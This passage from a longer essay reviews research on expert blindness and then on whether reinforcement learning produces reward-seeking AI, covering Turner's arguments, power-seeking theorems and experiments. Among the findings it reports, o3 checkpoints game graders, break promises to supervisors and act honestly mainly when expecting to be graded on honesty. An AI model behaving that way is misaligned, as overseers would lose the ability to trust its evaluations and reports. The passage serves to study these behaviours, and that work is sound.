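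After several problems that yield to the same rule, the volunteer gets jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20. But it is much quicker to fill A and pour off C, because 23 − 3 = 20. More than 80% of Luchins's volunteers missed the shorter method, according to the review of his work by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*

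Missing a shortcut does little harm, but Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the old rule gives 42, whereas 28 − 3 gives 25. Of the people who had practised the old rule, 64% failed this problem, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the practice.

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. It meets the definition of trained incapacity, because practice kept people from seeing a solution that nearly everyone else could see. The experiment is also good evidence that practice was the cause, since the experimenter decided who practised. But the "training" was a few sums that all had the same solution, whereas professionals learn many methods and, ideally, when each one applies.

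Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested the effect on strong chess players. They asked the players to find the shortest win in a position that White could win in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move sequence. Players who offered the smothered mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, so that only the three-move win worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) gives the share of players at each skill level who found the three-move win. Skill is in standard deviations above the average player, and one standard deviation is 200 chess rating points.

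| Level | Skill | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | average | not tested | 0% |

All the stronger players could find the quicker win once the familiar one was removed, so they had the skill to find it. With the familiar win on the board, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. A player almost never loses an ordinary game to somebody that much weaker.

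The researchers then tracked the eyes of a new group of Candidate Masters. After spotting the smothered mate, these players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and none of them found the three-move win. They seem to have been sincere, so asking experts whether they have considered the alternatives may not reveal a blind spot.

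These results support only part of what Veblen and Kahn claimed. Knowing a familiar solution did keep some experts from finding the other one. But Veblen's claim implies that the most highly trained players would be affected most, and they were affected least. Half the International Masters escaped the effect, while no Candidate Master did. The experiment also doesn't show that weaker players would have noticed what Candidate Masters missed, because the weaker players never saw the version with two solutions. An amateur who had never heard of the smothered mate would not be distracted by it, but might not be good enough to find the other win.

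An earlier chess experiment shows that practice can correct one oversight and leave a similar one in place. Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 players a position with a smothered mate and two shorter wins, and ten of them missed both shorter wins. Half the players then practised one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When they saw the original position again, each group found the win it had practised and missed the other. Agre had a similar experience when he replaced one vocabulary with another and started noticing whatever the new one had names for.

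The effect also seems to depend on the familiar answer being good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. If this carries over to other kinds of work, experts are more likely to stop looking for alternatives when their usual method gives an acceptable answer than when it visibly fails.

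In some other experiments, more knowledge did do more harm. Jennifer Wiley gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. Given "plate", "broken" and "shot", a baseball fan may get stuck on "home plate" and miss "glass". The more people knew about baseball, the worse they did on items where that knowledge suggested a wrong answer. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge, and found that changes to its deep structure hurt experts' play more than novices'. That resembles Merton's point about changed circumstances, although the experts still won more often under the new rules. Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies test experts outside their field, since a baseball expert is not an expert in word puzzles. They also mention a study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of the water in a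 tilted glass, but a more controlled repetition found the opposite.

### Gorillas in scans and fingerprints

The best-known experiment on expert blindness is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had hidden a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and more than half of them had looked straight at it.

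Drew and his colleagues gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla, so there is no sign that medical training made the radiologists miss it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that so few people in either group saw the gorilla that the experiment cannot establish whether expertise helps or harms. It does establish that both radiologists and untrained people can miss something in plain view while concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

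*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of this kind, covering 1,153 people. Overall, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times the novices', but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with a modest disadvantage for experts, no difference or a fair-sized advantage. Whether the object was related to the experts' work made no notable difference.

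The average combines studies that point in opposite directions. In a simulated traffic stop, 42% of police trainees and 67% of experienced officers noticed a pistol on the dashboard. In a video of simulated surgery, medical students were better than certified anaesthetists at noticing two warning signs, a movement of the patient's head and a leaking catheter. On average, about 61% of the students and 32% of the anaesthetists noticed each sign. The officers had presumably learned to look for guns. The anaesthetists may have learned to ignore the places where the warning signs appeared, but they were also older than the students, who may simply have been more alert.

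Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, tested whether experts miss things they have learned to ignore. Fingerprint analysts decide whether two prints came from the same finger. Pressing harder thickens the ridges in a print, so analysts learn to disregard thickness and attend to the pattern. Robson and Tangen blended a large image of a gorilla into a print so that it looked like a patch of thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 analysts did, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair of prints. When other participants saw a print with a small gorilla at the edge, six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, which is not a reliable difference.

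This is the best direct evidence that training can narrow what experts see, and it suggests that they miss what they have learned to treat as noise. But the study had only 40 participants, and the analysts were on average about 20 years older than the novices. The difference between the groups is statistically significant if one counts participants who mentioned the gorilla when questioned afterwards, but not if one counts only those who mentioned it during the task. Robson and Tangen reply that age or motivation should have had the same effect on who noticed the small gorilla, and it did not. Like Kahn, they regard the narrowness as part of the skill, not a fault. The analysts judged 93% of the prints correctly, compared with 69% for the novices.

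A much larger study offers little support for the idea that experts generally notice less as they gain experience. Among 699 anaesthetists and trainees who reviewed a patient's case online, only 34 reported the gorilla's head in the chest X-ray. Two of the 74 people with at least 16 years' experience noticed it (2.7%), compared with nine of the 168 with five years or less (5.4%). Veblen would predict a difference in this direction, but this one depends on only a few people.

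Gorilla studies also measure something rather remote from alignment research. Participants had seconds or minutes to notice an object in front of them. A researcher who models one AI with one owner has months to remember that there will be other owners, and colleagues may point it out. Those other owners are also absent from the model, so the researcher has to think of them rather than see them. The chess experiments are a closer match because the players also had to think of something, but they had no time to go and read about the problem.

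### Economics students: training or selection?

Experts also differ from novices because they chose their field. The longest-running effort to separate this self-selection from the effect of training is in economics, where the standard models describe people who pursue their own interests. The studies measure how students behave and what they expect of others, not what they notice. But they show how hard it is to attribute an effect to a course of study, even when researchers can observe the students directly.

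In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Economics majors refused to cooperate about 60% of the time, and other students about 39%. The two groups might already have differed before they started their courses, so the researchers also questioned students at the beginning and end of a term in three Cornell classes, two in introductory microeconomics and one in astronomy. They asked, for example, whether the student would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether a stranger would. Answers moved towards dishonesty or cynicism more often in the economics class taught by a specialist in game theory than in the astronomy class. The shift was smaller in the other economics class, whose lecturer worked on development in Maoist China.

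Following the same people over time removes the differences they arrived with, but the students had chosen their courses, and those who chose the game theorist might have been changing anyway. What people say they would do with a lost envelope may also differ from what they do. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen tested this in 1996 by leaving envelopes containing $10 in lecture rooms. Students in economics classes returned 56%, while students in other classes returned 31%.

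Later researchers used records of real donations. At the University of Zurich, students decide each semester whether to give to two funds for students in need. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that studying economics did not make students give less, and that the differences between fields came from who chose to study them. In *Selection or Indoctrination* (2011), Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found that University of Washington students who went on to major in economics gave less than other students, but their economics courses did not reduce their giving further. Taking economics did reduce giving among students who majored in something else.

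If that pattern is general, comparing specialists with everyone else will mostly measure selection into the field, and the effect of training will show up in people who took a course or two and then left. A researcher studying the effects of decision theory might therefore learn more from biologists who take one course in it than from people who have spent their careers on it.

Random assignment deals with selection directly. John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee, in *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2018), assigned short economics lessons at random. A lesson that included the assumption of self-interest made people play more selfishly in three of four standard games. This is clear evidence that exposure to a formal assumption can change behaviour, at least for the next few minutes. However, the participants may have taken the lesson as a hint about how the experimenters wanted them to play.

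### What surveys of AI researchers can show

AI researchers also chose their training, and nobody has followed them through it in this way. The available surveys compare different groups at a single point in time.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They sorted the survey respondents by main area of work: 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical (psychology, social science and the study of how people use computers), 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy and ethics. Each respondent rated four risks: that programmers' skills will erode, that minority languages will decline, that biased AI tools will make unfair decisions, and that AI will cause human extinction. They also rated several ways of studying each risk, only some of which involved collecting evidence from people. For extinction,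 the methods included running computational tests for signs of misaligned values and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems about worrying behaviour they had seen.

Technical researchers favoured the methods involving people less than sociotechnical researchers did, by an estimated 0.32 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.017). Sociotechnical researchers preferred those methods by an estimated 0.74 points, so technical researchers still leaned towards them, at least for serious harms that are already happening. The gap between the disciplines was about as large as the gap between present and future harms in the same model.

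The governance researchers' answers make it doubtful that mathematics explains this. Their backgrounds are in policy, law and economics, yet their preference for methods involving people was 0.24 points below that of the sociotechnical group. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is close to the technical researchers' figure. Governance and technical researchers were also about equally unsure how to carry out research with people, and about equally inclined to use existing data instead. The sociotechnical researchers stand out because they have learned to do such studies and think well of them, as one would expect of any group trained in a method.

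The interviews contain some evidence that training narrows what researchers notice. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate than quantitative ones". Another described a project that took the definition of a bad output as given, and said that defining it was the hard part. But much of what the interviewees described was research that people recognized but neglected. One had fully planned a $300,000 study but lost the grant for it. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. One theorist avoided studies with people for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. In the survey, lack of time was the biggest obstacle overall, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, while doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust scored only 1.2. People in every discipline said they valued this kind of research more than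 they practised it, which suggests that they already see the gap and that changing their education would not fund the missing studies.

Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in how serious researchers thought the four risks were (p = 0.172). The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that technical researchers dismiss social harms once someone describes them. Governance researchers did, however, think it more likely that the harms had already appeared.

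We cannot tell from this agreement whether training hides risks, because Bo and colleagues supplied the risks. Someone who would never have thought of language loss can still rate it as serious after reading a paragraph about it. The radiologists in Drew's study would no doubt have agreed that a gorilla in a lung scan was abnormal if somebody had pointed to it. To test for omission or neglect, a survey would have to describe an AI system, ask people to list what could go wrong, and only then show them the risks they had left out. Researchers' record of foreseeing particular failures is separate evidence that does not depend on a questionnaire.

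Most participants came through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and the interviewees volunteered. Bo and colleagues think that people sceptical of research with human subjects were probably less likely to take part, in which case the real gap between disciplines may be wider. Bo and colleagues all do such research themselves and argue for more of it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at a different sort of training, familiarity with AI safety concepts. The 111 respondents, mostly machine learning researchers, rated how well they knew four safety terms and four machine learning terms, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Those who knew the safety terms less well tended to be less worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than oneself,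 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

The term most relevant to formal frameworks is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, as the coffee robot did when it disabled its switch. According to the abstract, 21% of experts "had heard of" it. But in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and more if any of the 63% recognised the name. The abstract therefore understates how familiar machine learning researchers were with the term.

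Even the correct figures are uncertain. About 10% of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to reply. The comparison between safety researchers and everyone else also depends on very few safety researchers, who came mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The published percentages are consistent with eight safety researchers among 86 people who stated their job. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

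Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some respondents evidently saw the danger without knowing the vocabulary, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves but most barely knew the technical term for the idea.

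Field also included a small experiment in which respondents were randomly assigned one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and each read for a few minutes, so the result does not rule out an effect of longer study. But this was the only part of the survey that randomly assigned what respondents read, and it does not support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle.

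If Field's explanation is even partly right, it counts against a simple version of trained incapacity. The argument for instrumental convergence relies on the expected-utility framework, so people who had learned that framework would be seeing a danger that machine learning researchers miss if they have never studied it. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew somewhat less about machine learning and engineering. Each group may be missing what the other knows, or people may simply have read what interested them.

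### Who works with whom

Researchers' blind spots matter less if they work with people who don't share them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, classified authors by their papers, and mapped their co-authorships. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

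The separation is real but less stark than the headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% counted as mixed, meaning they had worked on topics from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps: the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from a few researchers writing with many others, as happens in most sciences.

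Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of what people know, because researchers can learn about a risk from a paper without collaborating with its author. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence, so their figures don't measure whether safety researchers read work on ethics. The division between safety and ethics also does not separate mathematicians from other researchers, since much fairness research is mathematical and a good deal of safety research is experimental. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's explanation, that researchers neglect what lies outside their field, fits the pattern at least as well as one based on formal training.

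Bo and colleagues offer some evidence that is more direct. Technical researchers in their study reported collaborating across areas less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. This could allow a blind spot to persist, but it could equally result from having different problems to solve, or from advisers who reward benchmark scores, as one doctoral student complained.

Surveys and network studies record patterns, but explaining how those patterns arise requires studying how the field works from day to day. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues did this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which examined four sites: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, several overlapping groups had merged into one community through a shared interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most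 good with limited resources), the long-term future and the risk of extinction. The community's recruitment and research now reinforce each other, because the forums and advisers that attract newcomers also shape their view of which problems matter, and the newcomers then produce research on those problems.

A study like this can identify one route by which people come to share a view of what is important, but without a comparison group it cannot show what the same people would have noticed had they taken another route. It also attributes the shared view mainly to moral commitments and institutions, which may have little to do with mathematics. If mathematical training were the main cause, philosophers and mathematicians should still worry about different things after they join, and mathematicians who never joined should overlook some of the same risks as those who did. A survey could test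 this by recording what people studied, how they entered the field, and which risks they list unprompted.

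## The dispute over whether trained systems seek reward

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argued that researchers had mistaken reward, a number that a training program uses to adjust an AI system, for something that the trained system wants. He thinks many of them took this belief from a formula that does not support it, which is the kind of error one would expect if formal training misleads AI researchers. If he was right, part of the field was preparing for a danger it had inferred from the word "reward".

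### How reward enters an update

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a system might take. Suppose a robot that finds a wrapper on the floor can put it in the bin, for a reward of 1, or walk past it, for a reward of 0. Its policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probability that it bins the wrapper is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

At the start θ is 0, so *p* is 0.5. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, let the system act and then change θ according to the reward *R*:

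$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha R\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial\theta}$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave to the action the robot just took, and α is a step size, say 2. The last term gives the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. For this robot, that term equals 1 − *p* after the robot bins the wrapper and −*p* after it walks past.

If the robot bins the first wrapper, θ rises by 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, and *p* goes from 0.50 to 0.73. If it bins the next one too, θ rises by 2 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.54, and *p* reaches 0.82. If it walks past, the reward is 0, which makes the step 0, so θ and *p* stay the same.

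On average these steps raise the expected reward, so it is fair to say that the training procedure maximises reward. But the robot never receives the reward value. When training ends, the engineers can delete the reward function, and the robot will still bin 82% of the wrappers it finds.

The update also depends on which actions the robot tries. Suppose a third action, tampering with the computer that keeps the score, would give a reward of 100. The policy with the highest expected reward would tamper every time. But if the robot never tries tampering, that reward is never used in an update.

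A robot with one adjustable number is too simple to want anything. A large neural network has billions of them, and it might bin wrappers out of something like a habit of tidying, or because it has worked out that its actions are being scored. Either way, it takes the same action and earns the same reward of 1, and the update strengthens whatever produced the action. To tell which it was, researchers have to observe the system in a situation where tidying and scoring well require different actions.

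### Turner's argument and the replies

Turner used "reward optimizer" to mean a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He argued that policy-gradient training would not normally produce one. While a robot is binning rubbish, it is mostly processing information about rubbish, so the reward mostly strengthens that processing. The robot might later learn that pressing a certain button triggers the reward, but it would have no habit of acting for the sake of reward. Pressing the button would also lead to an update that made it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy, so if it had come to care about tidying, it would have a reason not to press it.

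People who expected reward-seeking could cite theorems proving that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner answered that these theorems assume the system explores far more than any real one would. A robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, whose brains learn from reward, everyone would end up taking cocaine, even if they had to travel far to get it.

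Turner blamed the error on the field's language. In everyday English, a reward is something people want, and the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He proposed thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater" instead, which makes it less tempting to assume that an AI would want it. He admitted that he still held the mistaken belief when he completed his doctorate on the theory.

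Some readers doubted that many researchers had made this mistake. Eric Drexler had warned in 2019 against equating reinforcement learning systems with reward-seeking agents, and Turner had met alignment researchers who already understood the difference. One commenter was surprised by the charge but granted that Turner's few quotations supported it, and guessed that the cause was partly loose wording and partly real error. Turner later gave a more prominent example, Yudkowsky's widely read 2022 list of reasons to expect an AI catastrophe. Turner said the list treated reward-seeking as following from the nature of reinforcement learning. A handful of quotations can show that some influential people made the mistake, but not how common it was.

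Other critics accepted Turner's distinction but still expected training to produce reward-seekers. They argued that a system that understands its situation well should earn more reward by choosing whatever will score highly than by trying to do the task, so training will tend to select for reward-seeking. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

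Turner's reply works as long as the three coincide. But graders make mistakes, and when one gives high marks to bad work, a system that aims at the marks gets more reward than one that aims at the task, so training favours the reward-seeker. How much this matters depends on how often graders are wrong and on whether the system can tell when they are.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The gap between the best policy and the policy that training produces also affects Turner's own best-known results. In 2021 Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often means staying switched on.

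For example, suppose a robot can either shut down at once or stay on and then choose among three other final outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99% of the assignments. As with the coffee robot, this doesn't require anyone to give the robot a desire to survive.

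These counts treat every order as equally likely, but a designer chooses the reward function and could deliberately give shutdown the 4. The theorems also describe optimal policies in worlds that the robot can observe completely. Turner and his colleagues cautioned in the paper that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to procedures that need not find the best policy, if changing the procedures' settings can redirect them towards many different outcomes.

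Turner later came to doubt readers' use of these theorems as evidence that trained AI systems would seek power. If a trained system doesn't pursue its reward function, what is optimal under most reward functions is weak evidence of what the system will do. The proofs are still correct, and the concern about power-seeking may be too, but supporting it requires an argument about training that the 2021 theorems don't contain. Readers who neglected the paper's stated conditions made the same kind of error that Thornley found in the use of coherence theorems.

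### Reward hacking and the problem of motive

By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that returned the answers a test expected without computing them. When people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong, he replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" had covered two different behaviours since 2016. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, as these models did. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function. Turner argued that almost all the reward hacking people had seen was specification gaming. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers led a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and it did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

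The shared word "reward" had nearly misled Turner too. He had drafted a post conceding that he was partly wrong about reward hacking before he remembered that his 2022 argument was about something else.

This distinction makes Turner's view harder to refute, since even frequent cheating by a model would not count against it. But he did say that a published case would count if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chose reward over the completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that tried to influence the reward signal itself. He predicted that this would not happen spontaneously, though he thought it more likely than he had in 2022.

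One reason was that Turner had found a mistake in his original argument. He had assumed that a system early in training would not know about reward and so could not pursue it, and that by the time it did know, other habits would have taken hold. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and machines that cheat before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about reward that the model already has. Turner explained that he had not understood language models well in 2022 and had been picturing a robot that learns from scratch.

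He also pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to test why an AI does what it does. A model might write that it should do something "to get higher reward" because it seeks reward, because it uses the phrase loosely to mean doing well, because its training data describes AIs talking this way, or because reward would help it achieve some other goal.

### An experiment on grader preferences

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that doesn't rely on what a model writes about its motives. A model's grader is the automated process that scores its work, and the paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the model's information about the grader and recorded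 how its behaviour changed.

The researchers could not just put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a transcript in which a model sided with users because it guessed that graders would reward this. They instead trained models further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers that described the preferences as established fact, using about 4,600 documents for each preference.

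They also had to rule out an innocent explanation. If a model learns that its grader likes double quotation marks in code, it may start using them because it supposes that users like them too. So the documents always gave somebody else the opposite preference. One copy of the model learned that the grader (*G*) prefers double quotation marks and that OpenAI's leadership (*D*) prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If *f* stands for double quotation marks, the measure is

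$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader and 0 for a model that ignores both parties.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, but that had learned to do so less thoroughly.

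They then applied the test to checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run intended to make OpenAI's o3 more capable. The run included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little during training. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

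Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
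|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking was already close to 87% before it had learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. After learning from them, the model remained about as dishonest when the company's leadership preferred honesty, but became mostly honest when the grader did. A safety test could therefore make a model look more honest than it is if the model expects to be graded on honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

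These checkpoints had not been through the safety training that normally precedes a release, and the researchers make claims only about the kinds of task they tested. They also could not rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) describes attempting the experiment during a training course, using published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or the effect may depend on details of the o3 run. In either case, reinforcement learning does not automatically produce the effect, whereas it would if reward-seeking followed from the definition.

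The experiment does not refute Turner's prediction, although few readers of his 2022 essay would have expected the result. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, whereas Turner denied only that reward would be a system's primary goal. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task has not abandoned the task for reward or tampered with anything. In one transcript that comes closer to what Turner had in mind, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4. But the researchers picked that transcript by hand. In evaluations they designed to detect such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints acted to suit the grader often but not reliably, in 39% to 42% of cases.

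### Training as selection

Since Turner's first essay, researchers have tried to work out when training should produce reward-seekers, and several have borrowed their mathematics from evolutionary biology. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behaviour gains from each batch of training:

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar{A}$$

Here π is the share of attempts in which the behaviour appears, *Ā* is its average advantage (roughly, how much better than usual those attempts score), and κη is a constant for the training method. For example, the wrapper robot bins half the wrappers at first, and binning earns 0.5 more than the robot's average reward. With a constant of 2, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the average of the robot's two possible first steps, 1 and 0.

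A behaviour that appears in 40% of attempts therefore gains 40 times as much from each batch as one that appears in 1% and has the same advantage, while one that never appears gains nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its link with reproductive success. In a model small enough to calculate exactly, the equation closely tracked how common a trait became, and a trait that no available action displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been. This supports Turner's original point about the button that nobody presses, and explains why his oversight about language models mattered so much, since their earlier training can supply the reasoning that reward then strengthens.

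More varied training may also favor a general strategy of working out what the grader wants over habits specific to each task. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. It uses the general strategy in 1% of episodes and a task-specific habit in the rest. If both approaches always earn the same reward, training strengthens the general strategy ten times and each habit about ten times. If the 1,000 episodes are instead spread over 1,000 kinds of task, training still strengthens the general strategy ten times, but each habit only about once.

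*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce "trait selection decomposition", a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It lets people test arguments that they have so far mostly made in words. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Turner mentioned the same possibility in 2022, but added that varied training would select just as strongly for a system that simply does the tasks it is given.

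Such a system might also aim at something other than reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from another model. It traces how a pattern of thought comes to influence the agent's behaviour after training. A pattern might spread because it aims at passing the tests, at the reward, or at having influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seekers have no special advantage over systems with the other aims, and that it is far from certain that any of these systems will arise. A researcher who looks only for reward-seeking, because reward is the term in the formula, could neglect the other aims.

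### Whether the vocabulary misled researchers

Researchers who used the formal vocabulary of reinforcement learning identified a real risk, but for incomplete reasons. Anyone who thought that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition had confused what the training procedure optimizes with what the trained system seeks. The experiments on o3 nevertheless found that the model increasingly acted on what it took its grader to reward, even against the people it was supposed to serve. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the model cares about its reward signal above all else, so the most extreme version of the fear still rests on the same confusion.

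If reward-seeking followed from the definition, developers could avoid it only by giving up reinforcement learning. But if it depends on how often a model reasons about its grader and how much it gains by doing so, developers can measure both and try to reduce them, for example by correcting graders that give high marks to bad work. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training as well as after release, because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model can look identical while they are being graded.

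It is less clear that formal training caused the confusion. Turner had a doctorate and still shared it, which is some evidence for trained incapacity. But in everyday English a reward is something people want, so someone who had never seen a policy gradient might well assume that an AI wants reward too. In that case, the training failed to correct a common mistake rather than creating one.

Formally trained people also made most of the corrections. Turner reached his view by examining what the update does with reward, and the researchers who then explained how reward-seeking could still arise used even more mathematics. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the field's language still holds it back. He wants researchers to describe models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence what it does, because these are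 closer to what training changes. The term covers a habit of tidying and a habit of pleasing graders equally well, so using it does not presuppose which of them a model has learned.

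## How two methods of rating debt missed a shared risk before 2008

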